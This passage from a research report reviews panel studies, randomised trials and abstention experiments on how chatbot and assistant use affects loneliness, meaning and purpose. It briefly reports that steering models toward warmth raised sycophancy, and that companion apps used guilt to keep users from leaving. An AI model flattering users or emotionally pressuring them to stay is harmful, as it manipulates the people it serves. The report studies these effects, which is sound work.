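| 24 months | −0.01 |

The effect grows at first because the extra use continues for a while and keeps lowering purpose. It shrinks later because both use and purpose drift back to normal. Studies of the same people would report an effect of −0.05 with either monthly or yearly waves, but twice that with waves four months apart. With waves two years apart, they would miss the effect almost completely.

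Nobody knows the true monthly figures for AI use and purpose, so a study could sensibly begin with unequal gaps between waves, such as one, two and four months, to see where the association is strongest. After that, waves every three or four months for at least a year would be reasonable, because a loss like Dana's takes months to develop. The period each question asks about should match the gap between waves, since a question about the past month, asked every four months, leaves three months of each interval uncovered.

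### What panels of AI users have found

The best-designed study so far concerns loneliness rather than purpose. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), participants reported in each of four waves how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at any given wave.

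Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, more isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. When they used a broader scale of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

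The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is fairly secure because it appeared on both measures, but only one question suggested that chatbots make people lonelier. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, based on an interview with Dunn, connects the difference to how stable the two measures are. A real effect of chatbot use would be hard to detect in a score that barely changes in a year. Alternatively, the single question may have picked up a brief feeling of isolation that never affected people's relationships. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the two effects differ. They would need the same kind of test to show that chatbots affect purpose and satisfaction differently. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

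Purpose probably resembles the broader scale more than the single question, because people's overall sense of direction tends to change slowly. If so, a four-month panel that found no effect on purpose would be weak evidence of safety.

Hedrih also reports that Folk and Dunn checked for confounding by life events, asking participants about moves, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. People who had been through a break-up tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. Break-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the association between chatbot use and loneliness, though a less visible event, such as a falling-out at work, still could.

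*Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for a similar period, about 12 months, but surveyed them only twice. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second. The study used the same six well-being items as Zhang and colleagues, so it did not measure purpose either. Intensive use at the start predicted intensive use a year later (0.43), which was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gave an indirect association of −0.03. The indirect association was −0.02 both for using chatbots as companions and for how much people disclosed. None of the three kinds of use had a significant direct association with later well-being.

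The indirect result is weaker evidence about the direction of cause and effect than a year-long study might suggest, because the link between use and well-being comes from answers to the same follow-up survey. Unhappy people may have been using chatbots more at that point. The researchers tried to address this by simulating people's use between the surveys. The association stayed negative but weakened as the simulated figures came closer to what people had reported at the start. This could mean that the effects of use fade within a few months, or that low well-being was leading to heavier use.

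The claim that companions reduce well-being by displacing human contact has a similar weakness. The researchers found that heavy chatbot users spent less time with people, but they asked about this only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether that time had fallen.

The lack of a direct association also offers little reassurance. For intensive use, the estimate was −0.03 (*p* = .51), which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.12 to +0.06. That range includes an effect that Orth and colleagues would call large. The estimate also excludes any harm from continued use of the chatbot, because the model held later use constant. Adding the direct and indirect estimates gives about −0.06, close to a medium effect, but 439 people are too few to establish an effect of that size.

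The study is more convincing about how use develops. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later (0.32), whether or not companionship was their original reason. A lab therefore has to ask people in every wave what they use AI for, because someone who starts as an assistant user may not still be one a year later.

For general-purpose chatbots, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. It used a latent change model and distinguished seven kinds of use, including conversation, advice, programming and translation. At a single time point, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and, through that loneliness, had lower well-being. This pattern did not appear in the changes over six months. Organising data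 with ChatGPT was associated with higher well-being at a single time point, while programming with it predicted a decline in well-being over the six months, which loneliness did not explain.

So the type of use that looked worrying at a single point in time was not the type that preceded a decline. The programming result could be an early sign of lost competence, or it could reflect a bad six months for programmers. Because the study tested seven kinds of use, one might also have shown a decline by chance. The study is worth repeating with questions about competence and purpose, since people use assistants for programming far more than for friendship.

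Most other research on companions is less informative about change. Pi and Hunter (2026), in *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions*, reviewed 17 studies that followed people over time. Most were labelled longitudinal, but none defined the term. Few tracked how people's behaviour or well-being changed during the study, and the others only compared people before and after. Pi and Hunter recommend clearer criteria for calling a study longitudinal and ask researchers to register their plans in advance. They also say that researchers have largely not explored whether companions supplement or replace human relationships.

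### When people drop out

*Living with AI Companions* lost 63% of its participants. People with higher well-being were less likely to return, as were people who used chatbots more intensively. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those in the second. Part of this difference must be due to less satisfied people being more likely to return, so researchers should compare people's later answers with their own earlier ones.

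Most of this loss came from people becoming inactive on Prolific, the paid-study website where the researchers recruited them, rather than from refusals. A year later, 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there, which accounts for about 704 of the 743 people who dropped out. Of the roughly 478 who could still be reached, 92% answered, so a panel that keeps its own contact details could do much better. In Folk and Dunn's panel, 979 of the 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys.

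The Character.AI study used a Heckman correction to allow for dropout. It used each person's first answers and other information to estimate their chance of returning, then adjusted the well-being results accordingly. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. The number of tasks people had completed on Prolific could be such a variable, since experienced participants were much more likely to return. But no correction can recover the missing people's answers. If some dropped out because their lives had lost direction, the study would miss that loss of purpose.

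In the follow-up, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI. A company surveying users inside the app would have missed all of them, including anyone who left because the chatbot had made their life worse or because they no longer needed it. The researchers recorded these people's chatbot engagement as zero, which would be wrong for anyone who had moved to a rival. The results were similar when the researchers left these people out, but a lab should still ask former users what they use now.

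### Changing products and a shrinking comparison group

A chatbot can change substantially while researchers are following its users. The researchers who followed Character.AI users could not find out how the company had changed its models or moderation during the study. If an update in March made a companion more agreeable, a single estimate for the whole year would mix the effects of the old and new versions. A company knows when it released each update, so it can record which version each person was using at each survey wave and check whether the association between chatbot use and sense of purpose changed after an update. But if everyone received the update on the same day, the change could also be due to the season or the news.

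The questions have to stay the same from one survey to the next, even when the product changes. *Living with AI Companions* asked people to choose one main use in the first survey and to rate several uses in the second. The new question was better, but its answers could not be compared directly with the old ones. The researchers could still compare people's own descriptions of their chatbots, because they had asked for those in the same words both times. When a lab improves a question, it should ask both versions in at least one wave.

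Panels need a comparison group too. Blanchflower finds strong evidence in many countries and datasets that young people's well-being has been low since 2020. Researchers using a panel of only young AI users could easily mistake a general trend for an effect of the product.

Non-users, the obvious comparison group, are becoming scarcer and less typical. In Gallup's survey, 82% of young people had used AI to look up information. Those who never use it may be unusual in income, education or opinion of technology, which could affect how their sense of purpose develops. Other people's AI use may also affect them, as it does Dana's colleague.

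The shortage of non-users is worse for studies of assistants than for studies of companions. In Folk and Dunn's panel, at least 70% of people at each wave had not used chatbots socially. For assistants, researchers can compare heavy users with light users instead. Gault reports that nearly half the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI no more than a few times in the past month, so light users were still common in late 2026.

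Another option is to compare people who have just started using AI regularly with people who will start later. In an invented example, one group starts between the second and third waves, and its average answer to the UK "worthwhile" question falls from 7.4 to 7.1 over that period. Another group, which starts after the third wave, falls from 7.3 to 7.2, so the first group's drop is 0.2 points larger. Before attributing the difference to AI, researchers should check the change between the first and second waves. If the first group's drop was already 0.2 points larger then, something else was probably responsible, and may have led that group to take up AI. The comparison requires people who haven't started yet, so the data have to be collected before nearly everyone has.

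### Panels that already ask about purpose

A new panel can't measure people's sense of purpose before they used AI, but some older panels recorded it. The most useful is the Global Flourishing Study, which began in 2022 and surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries once a year. It asks to what extent people feel that what they do is worthwhile, in almost the same words as the UK question, and how strongly they agree that they understand their purpose in life. It also asks about life satisfaction and happiness, so researchers can test whether purpose and satisfaction diverge. Its first questionnaire, written before most people had heard of ChatGPT, did not ask about AI use.

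MIDUS, a study of midlife in the United States, has followed a national sample since 1995 and uses Ryff's scales, which measure purpose in more detail. Its first three main waves were about nine years apart and ended in 2014, before today's chatbots existed. They can show how purpose normally changes with age, which helps researchers judge whether a decline among users is unusual. But they are too far apart to detect an effect that builds up and fades within a year or two.

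Adding three questions to a panel like the Global Flourishing Study would make it far more useful here: how often people use AI, what they use it for, and when they began using it at least once a week. The starting date matters most because it would let researchers line up each person's earlier purpose scores with the year they took up AI, even though the earlier questionnaires had no questions about AI. People won't remember the exact date, but with yearly waves they only need to get the year right. An AI company could pay for the questions and leave the data and analysis to the panel's researchers, who could also reach people who have never used the company's products.

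## Assigning people to use AI: randomised trials

A panel study can show that people who use more AI later lose purpose, but not that the AI caused the loss. A randomised trial can test this by randomly assigning people to use AI or not, or to use different versions of it. Researchers have run several such trials with chatbots since 2025. Most measured loneliness, mood or attachment to the chatbot, and one measured meaning in life.

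### What the comparison group does

A trial estimates the difference between groups, so its result depends on what the comparison group does. If one group gets an AI companion and the other gets nothing, the difference will include the effects of a daily break and regular contact with researchers, as well as the effect of the companion. These other effects can be large. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study, loneliness fell even among people who only answered questions.

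Giving the comparison group another activity removes part of this problem. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared chatting with keeping a journal, but measured momentary happiness, a hedonic outcome. A trial of first-year students, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), had both a journal group and a group who texted another student. Comparing a chatbot with a human is a harder test because it measures the chatbot against the contact it might replace.

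Other trials give everyone AI and vary the version. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared warmer and colder chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared text with voice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that had information about the user with chatbots that didn't. *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life* (Schöne, Salecha and colleagues) compared four well-being chatbots with a control chatbot. A company can run these trials easily because nobody has to go without the product. But if every version lowered purpose by the same amount, the trial wouldn't detect the drop. Ibrahim and colleagues added a group with no AI to their three versions, so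 their trial could at least partly measure both the effect of using AI and the differences between versions.

A group without AI is hard to keep that way. In one earlier trial that Guingrich and Graziano mention, the comparison group went on using AI and the internet as usual. Suppose that using a companion lowers purpose by 0.20 SD, and that 90% of the companion group uses one but so does 60% of the comparison group. The groups will differ by only

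0.20 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.06 SD

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD, researchers need about 390 people in each group. For an effect of 0.06 SD, they need about 4,400. Use of other AI can shrink the difference between the groups, so researchers should ask both groups about all the AI they use, not only the chatbot in the trial.

### How much AI, for how long, and whom to randomise

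The trials of repeated use lasted between five days and four weeks, and most assigned participants five to 20 minutes of use a day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 20 conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes in a month. Dana might use her assistant for that long by her second day at work. Trials with so little use can detect changes in mood or attachment, but they would probably miss any decline in purpose that develops over months of heavy use.

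Longer trials cost more, and more participants drop out. One compromise is to assign people's AI use for a month and keep measuring their sense of purpose and satisfaction for a year. That would show whether an early change lasts, but not what a year of assigned use would do.

Randomising individuals also misses effects on people around them. If half of Dana's office got an assistant, the other half would receive fewer requests for help, and both halves might lose some of their sense of being needed. The difference between them would then understate the harm. Researchers can instead randomise whole teams and survey everyone in them. This requires more people, because members of a team tend to resemble each other. If each team has *m* members and a share *ρ* of the variation in purpose lies between teams, the sample has to grow by a factor of

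1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With teams of ten and *ρ* = .05, that is 1.45, or 45% more people. None of the trials below randomised teams.

The table lists the eudaimonic outcomes in each trial. It counts loneliness as a rough reverse measure of relatedness.

| Trial | People and length | Groups | Eudaimonic outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996, four weeks | Five degrees of warmth; emotional or political topics; memory or none | Relatedness, through loneliness and social connectedness |
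| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text or two kinds of voice; three kinds of topic | Relatedness, through loneliness and socialising |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Replika or word games | Relatedness, through loneliness and social health |
| Student trial (UBC News) | 296, two weeks | Chatbot, another student or a journal | Relatedness, through loneliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI | Relatedness, through social satisfaction and feeling understood |
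| Akbulut and colleagues | 992, five days | AI with memory, with survey data or with neither | Self-efficacy, which is close to competence |
| Schöne and colleagues | 2,922, short-term effects | Four structured chatbots or a control chatbot | Meaning in life |

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most detailed of these trials came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the University of Oxford. Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user in measured steps, as a drug trial varies the dose.

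They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gathered about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained a second list of numbers, the steering vector, which made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it to the activations. Subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the vector, the altered model uses

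*h* + *λ* × *v*

where *λ* is the dose. The trial used the open model Llama 3.1 with doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At the positive doses the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the relationship. At the negative doses it was formal and impersonal. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models, and the median one released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.27, so the moderately warm version was fairly close to ordinary products.

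Written instructions to the model would have been simpler, but users can override them in conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

The vector also raised sycophancy scores, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of doses. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore be an effect of sycophancy.

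Of the 2,028 British adults who entered the study, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers also randomised whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without further contact.

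After the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points, about half because people tired of the warm versions and half because they grew to like the cold ones. Over the month, people preferred a moderately warm chatbot to a very warm one, and they found the warm versions no more helpful. A company that chose between these versions using first-day ratings would greatly overestimate how much users would prefer the warm one a month later.

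By contrast, participants grew more attached to the AI. Each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress. These ratings averaged six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They rose in every group during the month, and faster with warmer versions. People who had used the warm versions also scored 5.8 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood by the AI.

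The researchers also used a behavioural measure. At the end, participants could either say goodbye to the chatbot, which took up their own time, or leave at once. After a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-session study. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the difference may partly reflect who joined each one. Within the month-long study, participants who used relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye than those who used relationship-avoiding ones.

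Before and after the month, people answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connectedness, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The warm versions changed emotional health by −0.02 SD compared with the cold ones (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 SD (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals exclude large effects, but not a loss of 0.05 SD in emotional health, which could matter across millions of users. Because both groups used AI, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

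The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.09 SD lower than people who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session study, the policy group had improved by 0.16 SD and the emotional group had not changed, so the researchers suggest that emotional conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. That interpretation is tentative because the comparison between the two studies was not randomised. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that conversations about feelings do people more good than other conversations.

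Heavy AI users reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI, and 19.9 points more interest in future AI companionship. People in worse social health found the chatbot less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. These differences held across the versions. None of the 104 tests of whether companion-like conditions affected some groups more than others was significant after correction for the number of tests.

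### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues interpret the fading appeal and growing attachment using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

To look for this in individuals, the researchers estimated two trends for each participant. Liking was the trend in how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot after each conversation, and wanting was the trend in their weekly separation distress. Both trends rose for about 45% of participants and fell for 19%. Another 13% came to like the chatbot more but want it less. About 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency.

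The 23% is less alarming than it sounds. The classification depends only on whether each trend was up or down, so a tiny rise counts as much as a steep one. Roughly 68% of participants had rising distress and 42% had declining liking. If these trends had been unrelated, about 29% of people (.68 × .42) would have shown both, which is more than the 23% who did. The average rise in distress was also concentrated in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task, so some may have been sad that the study was ending.

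Comparing the randomised groups gives better evidence, because the study ended for all of them, so its ending alone should not explain a difference between them. For every 20 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. The difference was one more in every 12 when people discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version instead of policy with a relationship-avoiding one. So relationship-seeking behaviour seems to increase the share of people whose wanting and liking diverge, even if the share itself is hard to interpret.

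This split between liking and wanting differs from the divergence in Dana's case, because liking and wanting both concern the chatbot, whereas purpose concerns the user's life. Dana likes her assistant as much as ever and doesn't feel sad when she closes it on Friday, so she would not have been in the 23%. Someone else might feel sad at losing a chatbot that had begun to bore them, even if their work, friendships and aims were unaffected. Divergence also requires satisfaction to hold steady or rise, but in the dependency pattern liking falls.

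A lab therefore can't use signs of dependency in place of questions about purpose, but it could easily measure both. The trial compared roughly 800 people using warm versions with 800 using cold ones. If it had included a purpose scale at the start and end, and those two scores had correlated at .70, it would have estimated the effect on purpose to within about 0.07 SD either way.

### Why heavier use in a trial is still only a correlation

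Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic). They measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). They did not measure meaning, autonomy or competence.

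Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This finding is correlational because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, with average daily use ranging from about one minute to nearly 28. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT for longer and become lonelier, and adjusting for their answers from before the break-up would not account for this.

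The adjustment for dependence is even weaker, because participants first answered those questions after a week of using the chatbot, when some of the effect could already have occurred.

Adjusting for time spent can bias even the randomised comparisons. After this adjustment, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. But the voices led people to talk for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. The adjustment therefore compares people who talked for six minutes a day, which was typical, with people who typed for six minutes and were unusually keen. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice would look beneficial even if it made no difference. The safest estimate compares everyone in the voice groups with everyone in the text groups, however long they spent.

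Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the groups over the month. The researchers acknowledge that, because every group used a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

A trial can find the effect of heavier use by randomising encouragement. A lab might send a random half of its users a daily suggestion for something to discuss, and then calculate

effect of one extra minute = difference in purpose between the groups / difference in daily minutes between the groups

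Suppose the encouraged users average 20 minutes a day and the others 12, and the encouraged users score 0.04 SD lower on purpose. Each extra minute a day would then lower purpose by 0.005 SD. This assumes that the suggestions affect purpose only by changing how long people talk, so they should be as bland as possible. A suggestion to discuss one's life goals would break this assumption. The result also applies only to people who talk longer when encouraged, and they may differ from those who already talk to a chatbot for hours. An ethics committee might reasonably object to encouraging heavier use of a companion, in which case the lab could encourage shorter sessions instead.

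### Companions against games, journals and other people

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant overall effect of Replika on loneliness, social health or relationships. Their social health scale includes belonging in one's community, so it partly covers relatedness, but they list no measure of meaning. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more. Their result makes a dramatic effect from using Replika for ten minutes a day unlikely, but does not rule out a moderate one.

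Within the trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social lives more. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the researchers didn't assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, and participants estimated the effect themselves. The researchers also scored how far each answer was from neutral in either direction, so someone who found Replika very harmful to their friendships scored the same as someone who found it very helpful.

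The student trial is more informative because it included a human alternative. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. UBC News reports that they assigned 296 first-semester students to chat daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, to text another first-year student they didn't know, or to write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

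A mood survey after each chat would therefore have favoured the chatbot over the journal, but the two-week survey showed no difference between them. Students who texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

The comparison was not perfectly even, because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations (De Freitas, 2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*). A fellow student can also introduce you to other people, which may be much of the benefit. First-year students are surrounded by potential friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, suggests that an AI companion could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

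De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who got no such app. The two results are compatible, because a companion may be better than nothing and still no better than a journal. The six-week trial also can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of being given something helpful to do.

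Li thinks the chatbot conversations lacked reciprocity. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but Li says that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Giving and receiving support makes people feel that they matter, and mattering is a good early predictor of meaning. If Li is right, companions could leave users' sense of mattering unchanged or lower it, even when they improve mood. UBC News reports only loneliness and mood as outcomes, so the reported results don't test this explanation.

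Testing this would require careful wording, because some companions prompt users to give something in return. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional tactics when users tried to leave, including guilt over neglecting the companion. Since a user might come to feel very much needed by software, questions about mattering should specify people, with a separate question about the companion.

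### Agreeable chatbots and chatbots that know the user

Ibrahim and colleagues found lower social satisfaction among users of an agreeable AI, which is the closest result in these trials to a eudaimonic loss accompanied by immediate pleasure. General emotional well-being did not differ between the versions, but people who used the agreeable one became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI. The gap between their willingness to ask friends and family and their willingness to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral version, on a seven-point scale.

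The finding does not establish divergence. Satisfaction with social life is only partly a measure of relatedness, and a more direct measure, how well people felt others understood them, did not differ significantly (−0.08 SD). The researchers preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, not a main one. They report no measure of meaning and did not test whether the effect on social satisfaction differed from the effect on emotional well-being.

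The trial included a group without AI, but those people answered only the first and last surveys. The weekly answers therefore can't show whether the agreeable version reduced social satisfaction or the neutral version increased it. The conversations were also riskier than most, because the researchers built the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm. Agreement about the layout of a spreadsheet would presumably matter less.

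Single-conversation experiments conducted before the three-week trial suggest how the change might begin. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral AI and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). A monitoring survey could include the same two questions, since they concern whether to talk to someone close, a decision people face the same evening.

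Personalisation seems to matter less, at least over a few days. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, one had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in, and one had no information about them. People grew closer to the chatbot at about the same rate in all three groups.

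They also measured general self-efficacy, people's belief that they can cope with what they face, so theirs is one of the few trials with an outcome close to competence. Neither personalised version changed it compared with the ordinary one. The estimates were −0.09 and 0.00, but these are not quite in the SD units used elsewhere because they are divided by the variation left after adjustment. Five days is a short time for self-efficacy to fall, and since everyone used AI, the trial could not show whether AI advice itself affects it.

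More worryingly, people who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had their survey data did not. The difference between that group and the ordinary chatbot group was statistically significant for experts but not quite for friends. Because the trial had no group without AI, it is also unclear whether the decline came from getting advice from AI every day or from thinking about one's relationships for a week.

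Self-reports can miss changes in behaviour. The researchers found that the number of personal details in the conversations grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, yet people's own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ. People may also fail to notice that they are making fewer decisions alone. Akbulut and colleagues describe a trial by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. A study of autonomy could count how often people act on such advice and ask whether they still regard the decision as theirs.

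### The trial that measured meaning

Schöne and colleagues ran the four-chatbot experiment that Vannoy and colleagues describe in their review. Each chatbot followed steps based on earlier psychological research. One had users relive a good experience in detail, and another helped them express gratitude to a friend or relative. A third asked users what gave their lives meaning, such as people, roles and commitments. The fourth had them retell their lives as a hero's journey, with challenges, strengths and next steps. The conversations were brief, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI tools actually help us feel better*.

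According to that review, all four raised meaning in life, life satisfaction and mood compared with the control chatbot, and also reduced anxiety. People who were highly anxious or depressed at the start improved too. Even people who had been unwilling to see a human therapist became more interested in seeing one.

Both meaning and satisfaction rose in the trial. The chatbots may have improved both, or they may have improved people's mood, which then raised their answers about meaning. The second explanation is plausible because the chatbot for reliving good experiences raised reported meaning even though its exercise was about enjoying a memory, not about aims or values. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test whether the chatbot about meaning raised reported meaning more than that one did for the same improvement in mood.

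The questions may also have come too soon. Retelling their lives as a hero's journey suggested to participants how they should respond to a statement about whether their lives have meaning. Asking them again a month later, and also asking them to list their current projects, would show whether they had changed what they were doing.

Schöne and colleagues say that their results do not apply to all emotional support from AI. The trial by Fang and colleagues supports this caution. Some groups were assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, yet they ended the month slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, after adjusting for time spent. The two trials measured different outcomes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other.

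### Motivation after working with an assistant

Trials of assistants at work have mostly measured output, but some have measured people's interest in their work. In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* on four online experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants did workplace writing and thinking tasks with or without generative AI, then did a further task on which the researchers measured how they performed and felt. Work done with AI was better, but the improvement did not carry over when people worked alone. People who moved from working with AI to working alone felt more in control, but less intrinsically motivated and more bored.

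The eudaimonic outcomes here were sense of control, which is close to autonomy, and intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting in itself. When people went back to unaided work, their sense of control rose but their intrinsic motivation fell, so whether the change seemed good for them would have depended on which outcome was measured. Neither outcome is a measure of purpose; a nurse, for example, may find record-keeping dull and still see clearly why it matters.

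The loss of motivation may also be only a temporary contrast, because unaided writing could seem tedious straight after the easier task of writing with AI. To find out, researchers could assign people to work either alone twice or with AI and then alone, and measure their motivation on the second task and again a week later. Suppose motivation on the second task is 5.0 out of 7 in the first group and 4.6 in the second. If the groups are level a week later, the drop was a temporary contrast, but if the gap is still 0.4 points, using AI has changed how people feel about doing the work themselves.

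How people use the AI probably matters too. Wu and colleagues' participants used it to complete a task. In Vannoy and colleagues' review, the people who later wrote better alone had used it to practise a skill. A trial of assistants should record whether people drafted the result, edited it or simply accepted it.

An experiment lasting about an hour can't show whether a less interesting afternoon leads to a weaker sense of purpose over a year. Employers who introduce an assistant gradually could help answer that by drawing lots to decide which teams get it first. The teams still waiting would be the comparison group for a few months, and everyone would eventually get the assistant.

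## Taking AI away: abstention experiments

Most chatbot trials have asked people to use a chatbot for a few minutes a day and measured what changed. Their results may not apply to Dana, who has relied on her assistant for eight months. In an abstention experiment, researchers randomly choose some established users like her, pay them to give up AI for a while, and compare them with users who carry on. Dora Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student who led such an experiment, told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many researchers had studied people starting to use AI, but assistants were already common, and her team wanted to know what sustained use does.

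Some effects of introducing AI may take longer to wear off than an abstention experiment lasts. If Dana stopped using her assistant tomorrow, her colleagues wouldn't immediately start bringing her their drafts again.

Losing AI also causes problems. In a small pilot with Korean undergraduates, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) found that students became anxious and uncertain when they got less help from AI. The junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said AI let them finish tasks in programming languages they hadn't mastered, and several recognised that this autonomy depended partly on the tool. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* points out that people who give up social media may miss news from friends and workplaces that expect them to be online. Someone who gives up AI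 while their colleagues keep using it may similarly fall behind.

The effects of abstaining have the opposite sign to the effects of use. If using AI lowers people's sense of purpose while their satisfaction stays the same or rises, giving it up should raise purpose while satisfaction stays the same or falls.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The design comes from research on social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, run with Meta before the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week only.

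The comparison group also took a short break, so everyone was in a study about giving up the platform. This made participants less likely to adjust their answers to suit the researchers, and reduced the risk that more people would drop out of one group than the other. Because both groups took a break, the experiments measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

Some people assigned to abstain will use AI anyway. Leaving them out of the analysis would undo the randomisation, because people who do abstain may have more self-control, less work or a greater need for the money. Researchers therefore first compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they complied, to find the effect of being assigned to abstain. To estimate the effect of abstaining itself, they divide that result by the difference between the groups in the share of people who abstained, as with randomised encouragement.

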